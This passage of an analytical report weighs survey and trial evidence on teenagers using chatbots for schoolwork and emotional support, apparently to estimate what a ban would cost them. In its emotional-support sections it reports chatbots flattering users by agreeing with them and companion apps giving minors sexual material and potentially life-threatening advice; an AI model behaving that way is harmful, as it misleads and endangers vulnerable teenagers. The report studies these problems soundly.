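Pew also found that 10 percent of teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help. This figure is about their own behaviour and comes closer to the habit test, but it would include someone who does all her own work and has a chatbot check it. The share is 20 percent in households with incomes below $30,000 and 7 percent in those with $75,000 or more. An analyst who treats heavy use as illegitimate would therefore reject more of what poorer teenagers do, and ought to have a better reason than the amount of use.

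The Common Sense Media survey asked students more directly what they do. Of those who used AI for schoolwork, 63 percent used its answers in at least one of three ways: 35 percent improved them using what they knew, 31 percent reworded them to sound like themselves, and 25 percent used them unchanged. But 77 percent got help other than direct answers, such as ideas for starting or feedback on a draft. The two shares add up to 140 percent, so at least 40 percent of these students did both and can't be sorted into cheats and honest users.

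How many of these uses count as legitimate depends heavily on who is judging. Common Sense Media's press release, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), counts all 63 percent as offloading their thinking. But the report itself describes improving an answer as seeming more benign than the other two uses, and 66 percent of the students said AI helps them understand their work rather than just finish it faster. The institute that ran the survey gets some of its funding from makers of technologies it evaluates, but that is unlikely to explain the harsh headline.

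Students themselves draw the line roughly where the table above does. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reported a survey by RAND, a research institute. According to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, 45 percent of students considered it cheating to get direct answers to homework, but most did not consider many other common uses cheating.

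Schools often give students little guidance on which uses are allowed. K-12 Dive reports RAND's finding that only about a third of middle and high school students said their school had a schoolwide rule on AI for homework, and fewer than a tenth said their school permitted it. In the Common Sense Media survey, a third of respondents said their school allowed AI and that they understood the rules. Thirty-five percent didn't know or understand the rules, and 28 percent said the rules varied a lot between teachers. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2026) that teachers and students both struggle to tell cheating from appropriate use.

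### What parents accept

Pew also asked the teenagers' parents whether they would be okay with their child using chatbots for each of eight purposes. The percentages below are based on all 1,458 parents. The 4 percent who had never heard of chatbots make up most of the remainder in each row.

| Use | OK | Not OK | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 79% | 6% | 11% |
| Fun or entertainment | 69% | 11% | 16% |
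| Create or edit images or videos | 66% | 14% | 15% |
| Summarise an article, book or video | 64% | 19% | 13% |
| Help with schoolwork | 58% | 23% | 15% |
| Get news | 50% | 24% | 21% |
| Casual conversation | 28% | 45% | 23% |
| Emotional support or advice | 18% | 58% | 20% |

Parents approve of using chatbots for entertainment more than for schoolwork, perhaps because entertainment raises no concern about cheating. Emotional support is the only use that a majority reject. Approval of it is higher in the poorest households (30 percent) than in the richest (18 percent), and higher among Black parents (27 percent) than among White (17 percent) or Hispanic parents (18 percent).

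These answers are useful but inconclusive evidence for the permission test. Parents were judging categories, and a father who rejects "emotional support or advice" might be happy for his son to ask how to apologise to a teammate. Many also aren't the informed parents the definition requires, since 28% weren't sure whether their teenager used chatbots at all.

### Parents and teenagers see different conversations

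Berkane and colleagues compared what parents and teenagers write when they raise the subject themselves. They collected posts from January 2023 to mid-July 2026 in six Reddit forums for parents and two for teenagers, and used a language model to pick out those that mentioned companion products or described using any AI for company, support or role-play. That left 139 posts from the parenting forums and 1,489 from the teenage ones. The researchers checked a second model's labels against human ones on 100 posts, then used that model to label the uses, risks and benefits in each post.

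Teenagers' posts mentioned a benefit more often than parents' posts did (40 percent against 30 percent), and a risk much less often (31 percent against 69 percent). The benefit with the widest gap was emotional support, which appeared in 27 percent of teenagers' posts and 5 percent of parents'. Sexual or age-inappropriate content appeared as a risk in 47 percent of parents' posts and 6 percent of teenagers'. However, teenagers raised attachment and dependence as risks slightly more often than parents did (19 percent against 16 percent).

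Berkane and colleagues suggest this is because parents write about what they can see. A sexual message stands out in a chat log, and a child awake at 3 a.m. is hard to miss, but a conversation about a row with a friend looks like any other. If this is right, parents disapprove of emotional support partly because the cases they notice are the worst ones.

The study can't show how common any of this is, or whether chatbots helped the teenagers who said they did. Teenagers who post on Reddit aren't typical, and nobody verifies their ages. Parents tend to post after a discovery or a crisis, which inflates the share of risks, and some of their posts concern much younger children. With only 139 parenting posts, the 10-point gap in benefits would have a margin of error of about 8 points even if the posts were a random sample. The 22-point gap over emotional support is much less likely to be due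 to chance.

In their report on AI companions, Robb and Mann advise that nobody under 18 should use them, but also ask companies to support conversation practice for social anxiety, language learning and creative brainstorming, with clear limits on use. These recommendations are compatible because the first concerns current products, which Common Sense Media considers too dangerous whatever their benefits, while the second concerns uses that a safer product could offer. Someone can therefore support a ban and still accept that it stops legitimate help. That help belongs in the estimate of what teenagers lose, even if preventing the harm turns out to be worth the loss.

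### Putting a range on the legitimate share

To count wrongful blocks, an analyst needs to know what share of requests are legitimate. None of this evidence supports a single number, so the analyst should give a range for each use and carry both ends through to the final estimate.

For homework, a strict judge might count only the 37 percent of students using AI for schoolwork who never take an answer from it. A lenient judge who objected only to using answers unchanged would count 75 percent. For emotional support, 18 percent of parents approve, or 38 percent including those who aren't sure. These figures are stopgaps, because they are shares of students and parents, and the estimate needs the share of requests that are legitimate.

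Independent raters could supply a range for the share of each use that counts as legitimate help. Researchers would draw a random sample of exchanges for each use, from company logs or from conversations that teenagers donate, and remove anything that identifies the teenager. Teachers, clinicians, parents and older teenagers would then apply the tests without conferring, and could answer "can't tell". The low end is the share of exchanges that every rater passes, and the high end is the share that at least one passes.

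The raters should also report how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teachers judge the same 200 homework exchanges, each passes 160 as legitimate, and they agree on 170. They agree 85 percent of the time, but two people who each passed 80 percent at random would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is only 0.17 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.53. Of the 200 exchanges, 145 passed with both teachers and 175 with at least one, which gives a legitimate share of 72.5 to 87.5 percent.

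Berkane and colleagues' two human coders reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether a post described emotional support as a benefit. The language model's kappa against the agreed human labels was 0.57, so letting a model do all the rating would be risky. Raters of legitimacy will probably agree less than those coders did, because it is easier to tell whether a post mentions comfort than whether the comfort was good for someone.

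Researchers should publish each group's figures separately. If parents pass 30 percent of support conversations and teenagers pass 80 percent, an average of 55 percent describes neither group's view. Ratings will also depend on how much of a conversation raters see. Berkane and colleagues cite the finding of *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* that parents treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while experts look for patterns over time. A rater can judge permission and interests from one exchange, but would need weeks of the same teenager's conversations to apply the habit test.

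## How much does chatbot homework help teach?

A chatbot can give help that every teacher would allow without making the pupil any better at the subject. Teenagers rate the help highly. McClain and colleagues found that 26 percent of all teenagers called chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, 25 percent called them somewhat helpful, and 3 percent said they were of little or no help. This means about 94 percent of those who used chatbots for schoolwork found them at least somewhat helpful.

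However, the question was how helpful chatbots had been for "completing their schoolwork". A pupil who had ChatGPT solve ten quadratic equations could truthfully call it extremely helpful and still be unable to solve one in an exam. Measuring whether pupils learned anything requires a test without the chatbot.

### Doing the work and learning from it

AI help can improve students' work much more than their learning. In an early experiment in 2023, Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught the programming language Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that writes code. The learners with Codex did far better during the lessons. But according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), they did no better than the others on a test without it straight afterwards, and had at most a slight advantage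 a week later.

Students are also poor judges of what a chatbot would teach them. Contractor and Reyes let some undergraduates use AI to study an unfamiliar topic and barred the rest. A week later, they tested everyone without AI. Students who had been barred thought AI would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Those who had used it estimated 3.0 points, so experience with AI seems to make students' estimates more accurate. But in a Turkish trial with school pupils, those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Pew's ratings are therefore good evidence that teenagers value the help, but only weak evidence that they learn from it.

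### How to read an effect size

Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, in English schools. After adjustment for starting scores, pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks out of 35, compared with 11.39 for the others. The gap of 2.56 marks was 0.33 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was nearly 8 marks. If scores follow the usual bell curve, this gain would lift a pupil from the middle of the group to above about 63 percent of it.

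This is a big effect by the standards of education research. Contractor and Reyes cite Kraft's review of 747 randomised trials, in which the median effect on standardised tests was 0.10.

### Five trials with school pupils

Two of the best-known trials used GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied maths pupils in Turkey, and *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on an after-school English programme run in Nigeria for the World Bank. Their results are still useful evidence of how pupils behave, but they can't show how well a current model teaches.

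Three trials are more recent. One is the Medly trial. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports another, in which a team from Google and Eedi, a maths platform, tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Contractor and Reyes summarise the third, which Google's LearnLM team ran in Sierra Leone. Every outcome in the table comes from work that pupils did without AI, and "SD" stands for standard deviations.

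| Trial | Pupils | What they used | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, autumn 2023 (Bastani and colleagues) | Nearly 1,000, grades 9 to 11 | GPT-4 in four 90-minute maths sessions, either plain or limited to hints | The same practice with no chatbot | Plain: exam scores 17% lower. Hints: no difference |
| Nigeria, summer 2024 (De Simone and colleagues) | 759 who took the final test, aged about 15 | Microsoft Copilot in twelve 90-minute sessions with a teacher present | No extra sessions | English: +0.24 SD. School's own exam: +0.21 SD |
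| UK, May to June 2025 (Google and Eedi) | 165, aged 13 to 15 | LearnLM, with a human tutor checking every message | Pre-written hints, or a human tutor alone | Next topic's first question right: 66.2%, against 56.2% with hints and 60.7% with a human tutor |
| Sierra Leone, reported 2026 (Contractor and Reyes) | 1,423 analysed, grades 7 and 8 | Gemini's Guided Learning in half of weekly maths lessons for eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
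| England, reported 2026 (Harrison and colleagues) | 644 who took the final test, Years 9 and 10 | Medly, one activity of about 30 minutes a week for four weeks | 30 minutes a week of revision by other means | +0.33 SD |

The Turkish trial is the clearest evidence that doing better on homework doesn't always mean learning more. Pupils with plain GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than pupils without a chatbot, but did worse in the exam. Pupils whose version gave hints without revealing the answer solved 127 percent more, but did no better in the exam than those who had practised alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used plain GPT-4 as a crutch. Contractor and Reyes put the difference between the two versions at 0.18 standard deviations, so the plain one set pupils back by roughly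 that much.

The guardrails prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results. Banning the plain chatbot would have raised the pupils' exam results, while banning the version with hints would have left them about the same.

In Nigeria, pupils improved on both the test written for the programme and the school's regular English exam. The regular exam covered the whole year's work, so they hadn't just learned the answers to a narrow test. But the programme offered them up to 18 extra hours of English, with a teacher walking round the room, and the comparison group had no extra hours. Some of the improvement may have come from the hours and the teacher, which a school without chatbots could still provide in after-school classes. De Simone and colleagues can't separate these effects from the chatbot's.

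Only 64 percent of the Nigerian pupils offered the programme took the final test, and only 50 percent of the others did. The effects stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues adjusted for the missing pupils. But when they left out one large school, the effect on the overall score fell from 0.31 to 0.16. They also projected that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, but this assumes that each extra session adds as much as the one before, which six weeks of data can't support.

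In the British trial, a human tutor read every message before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent about three quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged, and they later found five factual errors in a review of 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because the model kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience. The advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, since plausible values range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The 10-point advantage over written hints is much more certain. But the trial measured the outcome with a single multiple-choice question at the start of the next unit, which doesn't test what a pupil will remember in a month. Google and Eedi were also testing their own products.

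LearnLM had no information about a pupil's earlier sessions. One tutor missed being able to greet a returning pupil by name, but the pupils LearnLM tutored still did well. This suggests that a chatbot can help with a maths mistake without a record of earlier sessions, which matters for the state laws in New York and California that limit a chatbot's memory.

Harrison and colleagues' comparison is the most useful for estimating the effect of a ban. Their control pupils spent the same half hour revising however they liked, and teachers mentioned BBC Bitesize, Sparx Science and printed worksheets. The gain of 0.33 is therefore Medly's benefit over the alternatives pupils already had. The evidence is weaker because no outside body had standardised the test, and AI marked the answers before class teachers checked them. Nearly a third of the pupils also never took the test, and more of these were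 in the control group. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### Does the average across studies settle it?

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier experiments, each with a test taken without AI, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. That is nearly twice Kraft's median for education trials, which would be impressive for a free app. But 0.19 is not a sound estimate of the learning an average teenager would lose under a ban.

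Many of the participants were university students, and some of the largest gains came from dentistry. In Wuhan, 187 dental students had a week of practical training, and those with ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher. In Cyprus, 77 dental students did one assignment on radiation, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.52 higher in a ten-question exam. A test on one assignment detects gains from that assignment more easily than a national exam would. Kraft's median comes from standardised tests, so comparing these gains with it makes chatbots look better than they should.

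The comparison groups vary too. Some experiments compare AI with ordinary study, others with written hints or good classroom teaching. What replaces chatbots under a ban would also differ between homes. De Simone and colleagues note that reviewers had criticised this literature for poorly defined comparison groups and a lack of objective measures. Most of the studies last only between a single session and a few weeks.

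A larger pool of studies doesn't necessarily give a better estimate for teenagers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found no reliable difference in effects by study length or model version. But it covers university students, who are older and have chosen their subject.

The average also hides the most important difference, which is what students ask the chatbot to do. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI tool and steered some learners towards using it as a tutor, for instance by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. In four of these, the steered learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests.

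Their own experiment points the same way. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later gain is less certain. Most of the students who used it asked for explanations. The few who had it do the work for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. This contrast is suggestive at best, because they were only 9 percent of the users and chose to work that way.

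### What changes at home

Those undergraduates all had the same time limit, and nearly all used most of it. A fifteen-year-old working at home can stop as soon as she finishes the worksheet. She can learn more per minute with a chatbot but less overall if she spends far less time on the work.

Chinese pupils seem to have done just that. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Pupils began using AI at different times, so the study could compare how results changed for those who had started and those who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18 percent, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores in the high school and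 college entrance exams fell by 18 and 24 percent over about two years, much longer than any of the five trials lasted.

The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it. Strömberg and colleagues think these pupils had AI do the homework for them. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users had only small losses.

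This is the largest study of school pupils and the most worrying, but nobody assigned the pupils to use AI. Although the method accounts for lasting differences between pupils, such as ability, it can't rule out that some turned to AI when they stopped caring about school, in which case their exam results would have fallen anyway. Even so, the loss was concentrated among the fastest finishers, as one would expect if skipped work were the cause.

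American data show a similar loss of study time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which a pupil can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school pupils spent on word problems fell by 31 percent relative to graph problems. The fall was 9 percent in middle school, and there was no detectable change in grade 5.

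Rismanchian and colleagues measured retention only among college students. In supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60 percent chance of success to about 53 percent. The margin of error is wide, from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using AI, and FutureEd points out that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. For high-school pupils, the study is good evidence of less time spent but only indirect evidence of less learning.

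Not every randomized experiment finds a loss. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proofs in which 75 students got access to AI help with homework earlier than 78 others. Their homework scores rose by about 2.6 points. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others averaged 71.5, a difference that could be due to chance. These students were adults, but the result is consistent with the Turkish version with hints, where homework improved and there was no visible change in what students could do alone.

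Supervised trials may overstate what the same tutor would achieve at home. In the British trial, a human could step in when a pupil got bored, and in Sierra Leone the chatbot was part of a lesson. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) reports interviews with junior-high pupils preparing for China's high-school entrance exam. Under time pressure, they resisted tutoring software that made them answer a series of questions they couldn't skip. A pupil using such a tutor at home can get the answer from a different chatbot instead.

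Some of these pupils had a decent reason for wanting the answer first, since it helped them decide how much effort to put into a problem. They also liked asking a machine because it was less awkward than raising a hand in class. So a shy pupil may ask a chatbot questions they would never have asked a teacher.

### What this means for a ban

Whether pupils lose learning under a ban depends on how much of their use is tutoring and how much is answer-giving:

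learning lost = (share that is tutoring × gain from tutoring) − (share that is answer-giving × harm from answer-giving)

Suppose tutoring adds 0.2 standard deviations and answer-giving subtracts 0.2, which are rough values in line with the trials. If 80 percent of use is tutoring, the average user loses 0.12 standard deviations under a ban. At 50 percent, the average user loses nothing. If only 20 percent is tutoring, as the Chinese homework times suggest, the average user gains 0.12 under the ban. A pupil who always asks for explanations would still lose 0.2.

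The formula overstates both terms because it leaves out replacement. A pupil who loses an explanation may find one in a textbook or a video. One who loses a source of answers may copy from a friend, and then the ban does little for his learning. The Medly result already allows for replacement, so an analyst should adjust only the Nigerian one.

The type of ban also matters. An adults-only rule for a consumer assistant can leave in place tutoring products built on the same model, the kind that produced the English result. It removes the general-purpose chatbot at home, where the evidence is most mixed. A rule that covered every chatbot would remove Medly too. New York's restrictions allow both explanations and finished answers, so they would change the balance between them very little. To improve that balance, a rule would have to make chatbots offer minors a hint before a solution, and the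 Turkish trial suggests that this would mainly prevent harm.

Homework help can save time as well as teach. Chinese pupils who used AI saved about 19 minutes per assignment, and a teenager with a job, a younger brother to look after or too little sleep may have good uses for that time. An estimate of what a ban takes away should include the time saved as a separate benefit, even for pupils whose exam results would improve without the chatbot.

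## How much do emotional-support conversations help?

An exam taken without the chatbot can show whether a pupil has learned maths, but there is no similar test for emotional support. A girl who tells ChatGPT about her panic attacks might feel calmer that evening, have just as many attacks next month, and never mention them to a doctor. So an analyst has to ask separately whether she felt helped, whether she got better, and whether she reached someone who could treat her. Surveys measure feeling helped reasonably well. The trials that measure recovery have mostly enrolled adults, and the figures on human care cover only what the chatbot told the teenager, not whether the teenager then got care.

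### Feeling helped

Nearly all young people who ask a chatbot for emotional advice say it helped. McBain, Bozick and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 (*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 2025). Of those who had sought advice from AI when they felt sad, angry or nervous, 92.7 percent found it somewhat or very helpful. The same RAND-led team ran a second survey that November and found that 91.7 percent did (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026).

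In the second survey, only 25 percent of these users called the advice very helpful, while 66.7 percent called it somewhat helpful. The only lower answer was "not helpful", so someone who got one usable idea from a long conversation would probably have chosen "somewhat helpful". The first paper reports ratings from only 112 people, 80 of whom were under 18. In the first survey, Black respondents were much less likely than white respondents to find the advice helpful. The second survey found no such difference, but it included only 16 Black users.

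McBain and colleagues warn that the ratings may reflect flattery. Chatbots tend to agree with their users. A boy who has fallen out with a friend may call a chatbot helpful because it told him he was right, even if that makes him less likely to apologise. Neither survey assessed the quality of the advice.

Robb and Mann found that 67 percent of teenagers considered conversations with AI companions less satisfying than those with real-life friends, and 47 percent considered them much less satisfying. But they asked all 1,060 teenagers, including the 28 percent who had never used a companion. Even if every non-user said "less satisfying", at least 54 percent of companion users must have said it too ((67 − 28) ÷ 72). Friends are also the wrong comparison for a teenager whose friends are asleep or are causing the problem.

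The evidence that practising social skills with a companion helps teenagers is weaker than it looks. Of the companion users, 39 percent said they had used a skill they practised with a companion in real life, most often starting a conversation (18 percent), giving advice (14 percent) or expressing emotions (13 percent). More girls than boys said this (45 percent to 34 percent). Another 60 percent said they didn't use companions to practise social skills. These two answers cover nearly everyone because the question had no option for teenagers who had practised a skill but never used it. The 39 percent is therefore closer to a count of who practises than a measure of whether practice works. It could also include teenagers who would have used the skill without the chatbot.

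### Does a friendlier chatbot help more?

Some of the comfort may come from how a chatbot talks rather than what it advises. This matters for New York's law, which bars simulated friendship with minors but not direct answers to their questions.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared the two ways of speaking. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15, and asked them to read two short conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot says that it cares and is always there to listen. In the "transparent" version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what many students go through. Both versions encourage the student to talk to the group about it. The children then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

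| Average rating by children | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Children seemed to feel much less close to the transparent chatbot and perhaps found it a little less helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that children found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant. That reading is generous, since the gap in helpfulness was 0.41 points, larger than the 0.31-point gap in trust that the researchers treat as real. The tests adjusted for traits such as age, and such adjustments can change which gaps count as significant.

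Among children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67 percent preferred the relational chatbot and 14 percent the transparent one. Their parents were more cautious, but 53 percent also preferred the relational chatbot for their child. Another 27 children didn't want to talk to either.

The children who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. On an anxiety scale with a norm of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the first group averaged 51.3 and the second 44.9, so neither was unusually anxious on average. The groups did not differ significantly in symptoms of depression.

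If these results hold in real conversations, a teenager under New York's rules would keep most of the practical advice but lose much of the warmth. The children who would miss the warmth most are also the ones Kim and colleagues worry could come to rely on it. But the children in this experiment spent about 15 minutes on a survey and read someone else's conversation of fewer than 200 words. They weren't upset at the time and didn't have to decide whether to keep talking.

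### Do people get better?

Trials of mental-health chatbots have found modest improvements, but mostly with older participants and specialised products. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 randomised trials and could combine the results of 26. Chatbots reduced distress by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (margin of error 0.24 to 0.46). If distress scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user would end up less distressed than about 64 percent of people who had no chatbot.

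In their review, Feng and colleagues define adolescents and young adults as people aged 15 to 39, so a trial could qualify without including anyone under 18. The most consistent results came from chatbots that select prewritten replies. Results for generative chatbots, which compose each reply as ChatGPT and Character.AI do, were promising but inconclusive.

Many of the older products deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them feel worse. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of these chatbots and reports short-term falls in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the earliest trial, depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more among college students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks than among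 those who received only information. Anxiety was much the same in both groups.

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot is the 2025 trial of Therabot, which adults used for four weeks. New Atlas' *AI in Health* reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression and 31 percent among those with generalised anxiety. These figures compare users' symptoms before and after the four weeks, so they overstate the chatbot's effect if some people would have improved anyway. If, for example, depression had fallen by 20 percent in the control group, who were waiting for access, only 31 of the 51 percentage points would be attributable to the chatbot. Therabot also starts conversations and asks about the user's mood, whereas ChatGPT mostly responds to questions.

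A larger trial assigned 995 distressed university students aged 18 to 35 to 12 weeks of conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list, according to ReachMD. Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, reported that the AI produced modest improvements in self-rated anxiety and depression and no serious adverse effects.

Two recent projects involve younger people, but neither can show whether a distressed teenager gets better. A trial in Shanghai, whose registry entry Syfrah reproduces, compares a virtual agent with a teacher for pupils aged 11 to 18. It tests how well they learn about mental health and excludes anyone with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot built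 on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to deliver a structured treatment for depression. The researchers evaluated it with simulated users and clinical experts rather than patients.

The adult trials still provide some indirect evidence. They show that people can benefit from working through exercises in writing with no human replying, and there is no obvious reason a sixteen-year-old couldn't do the same. The size of the benefit is much less likely to carry over, because people in these trials had usually signed up to work on their symptoms, and many of the comparison groups got nothing or a leaflet. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about her sister hasn't started a course of treatment, and she may have a friend to complain to instead.

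An analyst could reasonably use 0.35 standard deviations as an optimistic estimate of how much a purpose-built therapy chatbot helps a distressed teenager. Applying it to everyone who has discussed a problem with a general-purpose assistant would be a mistake. A ban removes this benefit only if it covers therapy chatbots.

### Do chatbots make teenagers lonelier?

Children who often use AI are lonelier than those who don't. In Common Sense Media's census, 54 percent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, while children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5.

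AI use could make children lonely, but loneliness could equally lead them to use AI. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 children, 400 are lonely. Half of the lonely children use AI every day to fill empty evenings, and 30 percent of the others also use it daily. That makes 380 daily users, of whom 200, or 53 percent, are lonely. Of the other 620 children, 200, or 32 percent, are lonely. These percentages almost match the census, so the census figures could arise without AI making any child lonelier.

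The same pattern would appear if chatbots took up time that children would have spent with friends, or if something else, such as moving to a new school, caused both the loneliness and the use. Common Sense Media cautions that one survey isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Because the census counted use of every kind of AI, some daily users may never have told a chatbot anything personal.

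Loneliness seems to come first for at least some children. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 48 percent had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31 percent of those who didn't find it hard. Many in the first group probably had trouble making friends before they had a chatbot. Lonely children could also turn to chatbots and then see even less of other people.

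Following the same people over time gives a better idea of which comes first, chatbot use or low well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, and reduced contact with other people helped explain the link. The result held when the researchers left out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey.

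This is more worrying than the census, but it still doesn't establish the cause. Someone who is losing friends may talk to a chatbot more and feel worse, but would have felt worse even without it. Only 439 people answered the second survey. The researchers statistically corrected for the dropouts, but no correction can fully make up for losing 63 percent of the sample.

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted every day for 21 days with Replika, a companion chatbot officially for adults only, while others played word games. According to the summary of results for 183 people in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships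 with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

That result doesn't support the view that companions cure loneliness or the view that they cause it, and it doesn't settle the matter for teenagers. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and three weeks of chatting on instruction may be quite different from a year of chatting by choice. For now, estimates of a ban's effects should include one scenario in which companions have no effect on loneliness and another in which heavy use makes it worse.

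### Comfort and dependence in teenagers' own words

Teenagers' posts on Reddit show how comfort can turn into dependence, though not how often it does. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 posts from the forum for Character.AI users, by people who presented themselves as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for support with their mental health, to make up for a lack of supportive relationships, or for creative play. They described lost sleep, falling grades, strained friendships, and going back to the app after trying to quit.

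Some of these teenagers cut down or left once they recognised the harm. Others left when their offline lives improved, or when the company introduced restrictions that frustrated them.

These posts don't show that most teenage users become dependent. Namvarpour and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "addict", "attach", "unhealthy" and "craving", which made sense for a study of overreliance but guaranteed that many posts in the sample would describe it. Berkane and colleagues searched for companion use more generally, and the teenagers' posts in their sample mentioned emotional support more often than dependence. Both samples include only people who chose to post, and a girl who got a sensible answer about a row with her mother has little reason to post about it on a forum of over 2.5 million members.

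The posts suggest that benefit and harm often come from the same use. A teenager may find it helpful to talk to a character that is always available to listen, and then stay up until three in the morning for the same reason. He would answer yes if asked whether the chatbot had helped him, and also if asked whether he had lost sleep because of it, so an estimate of the net loss needs both answers from the same person.

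In the census, 25 percent of children who had discussed feelings or problems with AI agreed that it sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do, compared with 3 percent of other AI users. Common Sense Media counts this as a sign of dependency. It may well be one, but a child whose family doesn't listen to him might also agree because the statement is true.

### How safe are the replies?

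Feeling understood helps little if the advice is dangerous. Common Sense Media rates the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental-health support an "unacceptable risk" for teenagers, and gives apps built for that purpose the same rating. In 2025 it also gave that rating to the AI companions Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, which Robb and Mann say easily produced sexual material and potentially life-threatening advice.

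Tests like these can show that a product is capable of a dangerous reply, which is a good reason for the company to fix it. Because testers look for failures, the results can't show how often a distressed teenager would receive such a reply. The results also go out of date. Companies have replaced many of their models since 2025, and Character.AI no longer offers minors the open-ended chat that Common Sense Media objected to. A new model may be safer or may fail in new ways, so each one needs its own test.

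Children's reports give a rough idea of how common bad experiences are. In the census, 17 percent of chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult the last time it happened. Robb and Mann found that 34 percent of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, more than half of them only once or twice. Both questions covered every subject, not just conversations about distress. They would also miss harmful advice that the teenager was glad to get, which is the worst kind for this purpose.

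### Finding human help

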